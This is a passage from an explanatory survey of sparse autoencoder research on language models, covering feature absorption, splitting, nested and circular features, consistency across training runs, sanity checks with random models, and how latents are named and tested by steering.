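To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find the latent that tracks a letter, or several latents if the letter's feature has split in a straightforward way. Then they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents activates. For each word, they estimate how much each remaining latent affects the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if one latent has a far larger effect than any other and that latent's direction overlaps at least slightly with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number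 of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer latents active per token. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same pattern, averaged over all 26 letters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. At that rate, the "starts with S" latent fails to activate on about half of the S-words, and more specific latents activate instead.

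Chanin and colleagues think their measure is more likely to undercount than overcount, since it ignores words where several latents jointly absorb the first letter or where the general latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to the position where it will write the answer. But spelling is unusual because every word has a first letter and many words have their own latent that could absorb it, so the rate of 0.49 may not hold for concepts such as sarcasm.

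Still, this is a problem for the plan to find rare concepts by training larger dictionaries, because the extra latents that pick up rare concepts also cause the latents for common concepts to miss some instances.

### Taking latents apart

A latent without holes may still not be a basic unit. Leask and colleagues investigated this with eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. These SAEs ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. The researchers also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

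Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent makes the smaller SAE's copies more accurate, the latent carries information that was missing. If it makes them worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and is now adding it twice. A latent of the second kind has to replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by direction. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as new if its overlap with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

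When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger one were new by this rule. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE has no similar latent, and its error is 22% higher on text where this latent fires than on other text. The larger SAE's error is 13% higher. Bussmann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the stitching study, estimate that about a third of the latents are new when a dictionary doubles in size. The rest mostly represent information the smaller dictionary already captured, but with fewer latents active at a time.

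Some of the latents that added no new information resembled *several* latents in the smaller dictionary, which splitting doesn't explain. They may be combinations of those latents, since training favours one active latent over two. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". This can happen even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

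If a latent is a combination, it should be possible to take it apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Theirs had 2,304 units and was trained on the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, with about four units active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The last unit looks like another case of absorption, because the Einstein latent contains a first-letter direction, as the "short" latent did.

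The researchers tested the breakdowns by showing GPT-4o mini, a language model, the descriptions of the units that made up a latent and asking it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so a lot of what makes the Einstein latent distinctive is missing from its list. Some of the parts are also odd. The latent for the Android operating system, for example, broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the cities are at best associated with Android.

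The units of a meta-SAE are no more basic than the latents it breaks down. Researchers choose how many units there are, and the units closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Breaking down a latent this way therefore mostly reproduces a coarser dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether such a set exists. Their experiments on two small models show that SAEs don't find one, but don't rule out that another method could.

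### Keeping several levels at once

If no single size is right, one response is to train several sizes together. Bussmann and colleagues do this with the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Their version for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and the whole set. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

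This means that absorption increases the error. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes much later, so the first copy can't use the "short" latent. If "starts with S" fires on "short", the first copy is *s* and lacks only *w*, for an error of 1, but if it doesn't fire, the first copy lacks both parts and the error is 2. The general latent therefore has to fire to keep the error low, and the later latent only needs to add what is specific to "short".

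| Measure, with 40 latents active per token | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE's gain is large relative to its loss of two percentage points in accuracy and about 50% more training time. Descriptions of its latents predicted when they would fire about as well as descriptions of the standard SAE's latents did. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and one for female names that still fired on "Lily".

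Bussmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the faults of large SAEs come from the training objective and can be fixed. That seems right for absorption, but the researcher still has to choose the five sizes, and nothing in the method prevents a latent from absorbing another in the same group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents will appear at a different sparsity level or in a new training run, a problem that affects SAEs generally.

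A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't record which specific latent belongs under which general one. Checking that the specific latent fires only when the general one does isn't enough, because a latent that fires on nearly everything would pass as the parent of nearly everything. The check also misses real pairs when there is absorption, because a general latent that doesn't fire on "short" looks unrelated to the latent for that word. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, on how parent and child work together to reconstruct the activation, and builds both conditions into the SAE. It reports that this SAE learns many more parent-child pairs than existing ones do.

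### Features that are not single directions

All of this assumes that a feature is one direction with a strength, which doesn't fit the days of the week very well. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, arrange both the days of the week and the months in order around a circle.

A circle takes two dimensions, but so can a pair of separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude would fail this test if they vary independently, and dog breeds fail because each breed could be its own on-or-off feature. In practice, the researchers measure how close a feature comes to being reducible.

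The researchers found the circles with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE reproducing points on a circle tends to use many latents with similar directions, each covering a short stretch of the circle. The researchers grouped latents by overlap and looked at the shape each group produced. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their measure of irreducibility. They found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

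Mistral 7B also seems to use its circle of days. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", it answered 31 of 49 correctly. Engels and colleagues replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. But Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for its calculation.

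If the circle is continuous, the name "Monday" covers a stretch of it with no natural boundaries. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this when "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in more detail, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a different conclusion. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the researchers pushed the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model when a train would leave, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate direction for time of day changed it by one to two hours.

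They also moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Activations from ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters, once they had subtracted the shift that the surrounding words give to all seven days alike.

So the ordinary names fit, but a list of seven names leaves out the order of the days, which the circle represents. Weekdays may be an easy case, since people treat them as separate too. Gupta and colleagues didn't test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, where the boundary between "blue" and "green" would be hard to place.

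### How a curved feature can use up latents

Continuous features could also inflate the feature count. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. They call this tiling. Someone who examined the latents one by one would find dozens of apparently separate features where there is only one.

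An SAE with a limited number of latents has to divide them between tiling common curved features and finding rare new ones. Michaud and colleagues model this with two numbers. The first, α, describes how quickly features become rarer as one goes down the list from common to rare: the frequency of feature *i* is proportional to 1/i^(1+α). The second, β, describes how much tiling helps: with *n* latents, the loss on a curved feature is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents *N*. If β is smaller, the loss from tiled features falls so slowly that it keeps attracting latents, and

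features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only 6.8 times as many features. Even one common feature of this kind can reduce the number found. In one simulation where every other feature was simply on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model. They also give a reason to think tiling may be a minor problem in practice. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early on, and the circles in GPT-2 do vary in this way.

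### Nested names

Splitting looks like less of a problem if latents can be nested, as human categories are. London, for example, contains boroughs, neighbourhoods and streets. On this view, the single San Francisco latent and the set of eleven are both right, and the goal is a hierarchy of names in which each latent has a place.

Some evidence suggests that the latents have such structure. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired in the same passage. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other English text. With three, the English group split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. A latent's direction predicted its group far better than chance. But the researchers chose how many groups to form, so the experiment doesn't show that the latents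 naturally fall into two or three groups.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, judge a dictionary against an ideal of one latent per concept, but they point out that this ideal only makes sense for a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. If the dictionary has fewer latents than the set has concepts, some concepts go missing or share a latent. If it has more, some latents are duplicates or never fire. The eleven San Francisco latents are duplicates if the set contains only cities, but they may be exactly right if it contains neighbourhoods.

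Treating latents as a hierarchy answers the objection about splitting, but not the one about absorption. A general latent in a hierarchy has to cover everything below it, and a "starts with S" latent that skips "short" doesn't. The model uses the general level too, since Gemma 2 2B relied on the "starts with S" direction to spell "short" even when the latent with that name was inactive. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of SAE on visual data and found that absorption, including a soft form that varies by degree, consistently damaged the hierarchies. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on what makes a good hierarchy of features.

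It is hard to agree on where one concept ends and the next begins partly because many concepts belong to several categories. Einstein is a scientist, a German, a famous person and a word that starts with E, and "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square". A simple tree would give each concept only one parent, so a faithful set of names would need to allow several parents for the same latent.

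## Whether the features found belong to the model or to the method

The latents in a dictionary depend on its size and sparsity, and also on chance, because an SAE starts with random weights that training then adjusts. If its latents are features that the model itself uses, two SAEs that differ only in their starting weights should learn much the same dictionary.

### Training the same SAE twice

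Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, differed.

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 5 in one SAE might correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. The researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent with a different one in the other SAE to maximize the average overlap between partners. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with an overlap of at least 0.7 each time.

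By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to name. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it. Its partner in the other SAE responds to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two directions overlap by only 0.10. So a description can be accurate even when a second training run does not produce the latent it describes. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

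Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that this is too pessimistic, and that researchers should make consistency between runs a goal and report it routinely. They measure it as the average overlap between partners, and their top-k SAEs for Pythia 160M reached 0.80. The gap between this and 42% is smaller than it looks, because partial matches count toward an average, their dictionaries were half the size, and they chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Consistency was also much lower for rare latents. Partners that fired on fewer than about two tokens in a million had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones, so rare concepts are again the hardest to identify.

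Song and colleagues also cite a theorem about when only one dictionary can fit the data. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* directions, and no two such sums give the same activation. Then a suitable set of examples determines the dictionary completely, apart from the order and scale of its latents. The number of examples in that set is

k × (number of ways to choose k latents)²

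For 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, this comes to about 10³⁶³. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle but gives little reason to expect it in practice.

SAEs trained on more data agree more closely on which features they find. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of the latents closely matched one in the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction accuracy was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, so a low error doesn't show that the dictionary has stabilized. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such dictionaries will eventually agree under four conditions, the most demanding of which is that there is only one best dictionary.

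### Why the runs disagree

Two runs can learn different features even if both closely match the true ones. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 80 known features and 160 latents, the learned directions had an average overlap of 0.95 with the true directions, but only 0.77 with the directions from another run. With twice as many latents as features, each run could use the spare latents differently.

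Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent from one run had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of latents recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Training on more data reduced the share that recurred in almost none, but it levelled off at around 8%.

Most of the unstable latents were minor. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing a random sample of them damaged the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did.

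The directions of the unstable latents also fell in much the same region of activation space in every run. If that region is a plane, for example, many pairs of directions describe it equally well, so each run can settle on a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs broadly found the plane, but the 20 features in it recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. If a model's features are like this, the plane is the unit to name, because the latents within it are arbitrary.

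Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents most important to GPT-2's predictions were less stable than latents chosen at random. Of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the predictions, on average 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

Delisle and Tan trace differences in latents between training runs to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the residual stream. These values can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a model's activations. A top-k sparse autoencoder can reproduce that direction with one latent, or with several that each point partly along it and whose other parts cancel out. Both options give the same loss, so different runs use different sets of latents. When several latents share the direction, removing one upsets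 the cancellation, which makes that latent look important.

With the dominant direction removed before training and added back to the SAE's output afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The share for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the most alarming disagreement, which is in the top 50, but not most of the disagreement overall.

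A small penalty on the sum of strengths also raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that the older SAEs, which use ReLU and such a penalty, agree more across seeds than top-k SAEs do. But the same kind of penalty also encourages absorption, so every run might learn the same "starts with S" latent with the same gaps. Agreement between runs shows that the data and training method determine a latent, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

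### Planting features and looking for them

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up the directions of its active features, about 20 on average. Then they trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the number of features and the average sparsity of the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction overlapped with it by more than 0.8.

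In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. In the other, some features appeared in one of every 16 activations and others in only one of every 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers expect in language.

| | Equal frequencies | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by the top-k SAE | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by the other three types | almost none | 7–9% |
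| Variation explained by the other three types | about 67% | about 71% |

When all the features were equally frequent, one of the unsuccessful SAEs recovered only three of the 3,200 but still explained two-thirds of the variation. This is possible because an SAE with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can approximate almost any activation by combining 20 well-chosen directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the top-k SAE did better because it strictly limits the number of directions used for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

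In the long-tail version, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. Given the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The top-k SAE's result is therefore better than it sounds for describing a typical activation, but not for listing every feature.

The experiment shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variation without containing the right features, but not how many features SAEs recover from a real model. Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent and argue that the correlations in real data would only make recovery harder. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, the top-k SAE again did best.

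Their test is probably harder than the real problem in another respect, though. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, random interference is typically about 0.45 of a feature's strength, compared with 0.05 in the earlier example with 8,192 dimensions. The top-k SAE's success with equal frequencies shows that the problem can be solved despite this interference, but the other three types might do better with more dimensions.

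### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores can tell a trained SAE from one that was prevented from learning properly. They used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token, and built three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, each latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
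- In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder weights are random and never change. Each latent learns only its threshold for firing and its direction.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction starts out random and can move, but its overlap with its starting point must stay at or above 0.8. Whenever a training step takes it too far, the researchers pull it back. The encoder learns freely.

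The best handicapped version scored close to the trained SAE on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept (0.69 against 0.72), and on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves others alone (0.73 against 0.72). The comparison looks different if each version has its own column:

| | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
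|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing (chance is 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, where the soft-frozen decoder is the best of the versions. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more of the variation in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in about two-thirds of the probing and editing comparisons.

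The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. An overlap of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. The result can be written as

direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so an overlap of 0.6 with something useful is large. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting close enough to a given feature to reach an overlap of 0.8 is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match with the feature, but every latent can still learn a substantial part of one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which restricts the learned part to 0.31, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. So the scores don't depend much on the learned part of the directions.

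The description scores stay high for a simpler reason. A description is about when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so their latents can learn to fire on something like expressions of kindness even if the directions they add to the copy are mostly random. The version with a frozen encoder is a fairer test, and its latents were much harder to describe, with only about 30% having a description score above 0.7.

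The editing score has a different weakness. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variation and did no better than chance at probing, but its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. That difference is too small to show much about whether either SAE found real features.

The experiment makes it hard to defend a dictionary by its scores alone. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the handicapped versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap between their scores on each measure.

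### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the SAE normally and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the token embeddings. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

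Another language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then tried to use those descriptions to predict where the latents fired. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models were similar, while those for the control were close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

Random models can yield nameable latents because text already has structure. A random model still gives every occurrence of "trainers" the same embedding, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. The random layers don't destroy this structure. If the input is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by any table of weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a sum of new directions with the same strengths. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with a ReLU might make the structure sparser. The control removes this structure because it no longer gives "trainers"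 a consistent embedding.

One latent from an untrained Pythia 6.9B fires on the word "trainers". Its description begins with "nouns denoting people who train others", but the texts that activate it most include an advertisement for Asics shoes, so the latent responds to the word rather than to the concept in the description.

So a high average description score is not evidence that a model has learned the concepts described. Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may still find much more in trained models than in random ones, and other experiments suggest that they do. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because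 a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be as rare as most words.

Training the SAE several times also helps to show whether a feature comes from the model or the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, most of the latents that had recurred across runs disappeared, although description scores could still be high. Since the random weights were the main difference, the latents that recur in the trained GPT-2 probably depend on something it learned. Some of them are simple, though, and respond to a single word.

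Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Some latents in the random models did respond to more varied tokens, but their descriptions tended to be poor. Only the trained Pythia 6.9B had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, which is hard to explain by the text's vocabulary alone.

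## How a feature is given a name

Most descriptions of latents are produced in much the same way. A program runs the model over a large collection of text, records how strongly the latent fires on each token, and picks out a few passages. A language model then reads the passages and writes a short description, because researchers can do this by hand for a few interesting latents but not for 12 million.

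Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical recent version. They wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people could check, so they needed names for the latents it relied on. For each latent, their program takes four steps:

1. It sorts documents into bands by the latent's strongest activation in each, with an extra band for documents where the latent is inactive.
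2. It draws ten documents from across the bands.
3. It cuts each document down to a short passage around the strongest activation, and marks every token where the latent exceeds 10% of its maximum.
4. It gives the passages to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, and asks for a description of at most 20 words.

The describing model receives only ten passages with some words marked, and must infer what the marked words have in common. It has no access to the latent's direction or to anything else inside the model that the latent came from. Usually more than one answer fits. If the marked words are Hackney, Camden and Islington, they could be London boroughs, parts of inner London, or just British place names. The description therefore depends heavily on which passages the program picks.

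### Which passages to show

Templeton and colleagues drew their published examples for each Claude 3 Sonnet latent from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. The strongest activations of the best-known latent, the Golden Gate Bridge latent, are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that such names give "a false sense of security", because the text usually isn't about the bridge when this latent fires.

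Whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is the wrong name for a latent depends on whether one counts its activations or adds up their strengths. In a made-up example, a latent fires with strength 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and with strength 0.5 on 900 tokens about other landmarks. The top 20 examples would all be about the bridge, while a random 20 would include about two that were. The name is right for only 10% of the activations, but the bridge accounts for 69% of their total strength (1,000 out of 1,450).

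Templeton and colleagues favour naming a latent from its strongest activations, because these affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak activations to zero could make latents more specific without making the SAE much worse at reconstructing the model's activations. This is a good reason to use the narrow name when explaining what the model does, but it doesn't help someone who uses the latent as a detector and treats any activation as a hit.

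The weak activations could be interference from other features, which a name should ignore, or they could mean that the latent covers related ideas, which a name should include. Another latent for Claude 3 Sonnet fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and Templeton and colleagues call it "transit infrastructure". Its weak activations include mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Perhaps the latent is about ways of getting through or across something, which would be hard to guess from passages about commuter trains.

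However, a describing model that is shown the whole range may choose a description that is too broad, such as "famous places" to cover both the bridge and the Louvre. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites earlier work in which giving the describing model more context made its descriptions vaguer.

Passages where the latent does not fire can make a description more precise, but only if they are near misses, meaning that they resemble passages where it does fire. If a latent fires on London boroughs but not on a passage about a Manchester suburb, that passage rules out the description "British place names", whereas a random recipe would rule out no plausible description. In 2025, Ma and colleagues proposed searching for near-miss sentences.

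The name a feature gets also depends on the corpus. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that the same unit could appear to have one clear meaning in one dataset and a different clear meaning in another. Suppose a latent responds to instructions that come in a fixed order. Its strongest examples would be recipes in a collection of cookbooks and installation guides in a collection of software manuals, so one researcher would name it "cooking" and another "installing software". Each name would also fit further text from the same collection, so testing it there wouldn't reveal the mistake.

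Dugan and colleagues ran one of their experiments on peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences. In that data, a latent that fires on any polite reservation would probably get a name about reviewers. Such a name suits their purpose of explaining decisions about peer reviews, but it might not fit the same latent on other text.

Gaps in the corpus are more of a problem for safety research. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists anticipating a model's problems before they appear "in the wild" among the reasons for doing interpretability, and situations that nobody has seen yet are the least likely to be in the corpus.

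### Naming by experiment

A researcher who doubts a name can test it on new text. Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, in several languages. It had the highest average activation of any latent in every language, so it isn't just a latent for the English words.

Their most instructive example is a latent they first saw firing on a short Python function that was supposed to add "left" and "right" but misspelled "right" as "rihgt" in its last line. The table lists the tests in order, each with a description that would have fitted all the results up to that point.

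| Test text | Fires? | A description that fits so far |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt variable in Python | yes | Misspelt variables in Python |
| The same mistake in C and Scheme | yes | Misspellings |
| "Turn rihgt" in street directions | no | Misspelt variables in code |
| Division by zero | yes | Mistakes in code |
| Asking for a word to be repeated −1 times | yes | Mistakes in code, including bad inputs |

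The name suggested by the first three tests fit everything the researchers had tried, but it was much too narrow. They then looked through the texts in the corpus that activate the latent. These included code that adds a string to a number, asserts that 1 equals 2, runs past the end of an array, or exits with an error code. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code. They didn't show that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect there are many other latents for particular kinds.

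Even this name may not be quite right. Programs often exit with an error code on purpose to report a failure, which can happen without any mistake in the code. "Signs that a program has gone wrong" would also fit all the examples.

The same method showed that a latent can track an abstract property. One latent for Claude 3 Sonnet fires on the name of a function if that function adds numbers. It fires on "bar" when the code defines "bar" as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. If "bar" only calls another function, the latent fires when the other function adds. No list of words would capture this pattern, and someone who saw only the top examples might have named the latent "short function names".

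A test can show that a description is too narrow, because the latent fires on text the description excludes, or too broad, because the latent doesn't fire on text the description covers. Ma and colleagues developed an automatic procedure that uses both kinds of error to refine a description over several rounds. It writes the description as a list of separate parts, so that a latent with two unrelated meanings can have both included.

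Revising a name doesn't always improve it. To be accurate, for example, the name "starts with S" would have to become "words that start with S, except 'short'" and every other word that a more specific latent has absorbed, which is closer to a word list than to the name of a concept.

A language-model agent can run the whole loop itself by proposing a description, writing texts to test it, measuring the activations and revising. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes testing explanations of neurons this way "at agentic scale". This should work better than guessing from ten passages, because the agent can look for a text like "turn rihgt" whenever the existing passages fit several descriptions.

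But an agent only learns from the tests it thinks of. One that kept trying new misspelt variables would become more confident in the name "misspelt variables" and never test code that divides by zero. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to generate unbiased text about a concept, which is one reason they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires on everything its name covers. And once an agent has revised a description until it passes every test, passing those tests is no longer strong evidence that the description is good, so someone has to check it on new text.

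### What a unit responds to and what it does

All the tests so far concern what makes a latent fire. To find out what the code-error latent does, Templeton and colleagues changed its strength while the model was running, a method they call steering. When they set it to three times its normal maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a sum that should have worked. When they set it to a large negative value on the code with "rihgt", the model answered 3, as if the spelling had been correct.

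The false error message fits the name, but it would also fit the name "an error message comes next", since the latent fires on the sort of text that error messages follow. Another result is harder to explain with the second name. When the researchers added a prompt for a new line of code and again made the latent strongly negative, the model rewrote the function with the mistake corrected. This suggests that the latent is connected with the bug itself, although the result was sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt.

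Templeton and colleagues also steered the addition latent. They set it to five times its maximum and gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum.

Steering is good evidence for these names because the researchers chose them from texts where the latents were active, then tested them on texts where the latents were inactive. But the steering strengths are extreme. Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was set to ten times its maximum activation. No ordinary text would produce such an activation, so the experiment shows what the latent's direction can make the model do, but its effect may normally be smaller. Latents also differ in how well they steer, and a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that their connections to later parts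 of the model predict which ones will work.

The text that activates a latent can differ from the text it makes the model more likely to produce. Suppose a latent fires on "San" and makes "Francisco" more likely as the next token. Someone who looked only at the text that activates it would call it "the word San", while someone who looked only at its effect would call it "about to say Francisco". Both names would be right, but a reader couldn't infer either one from the other.

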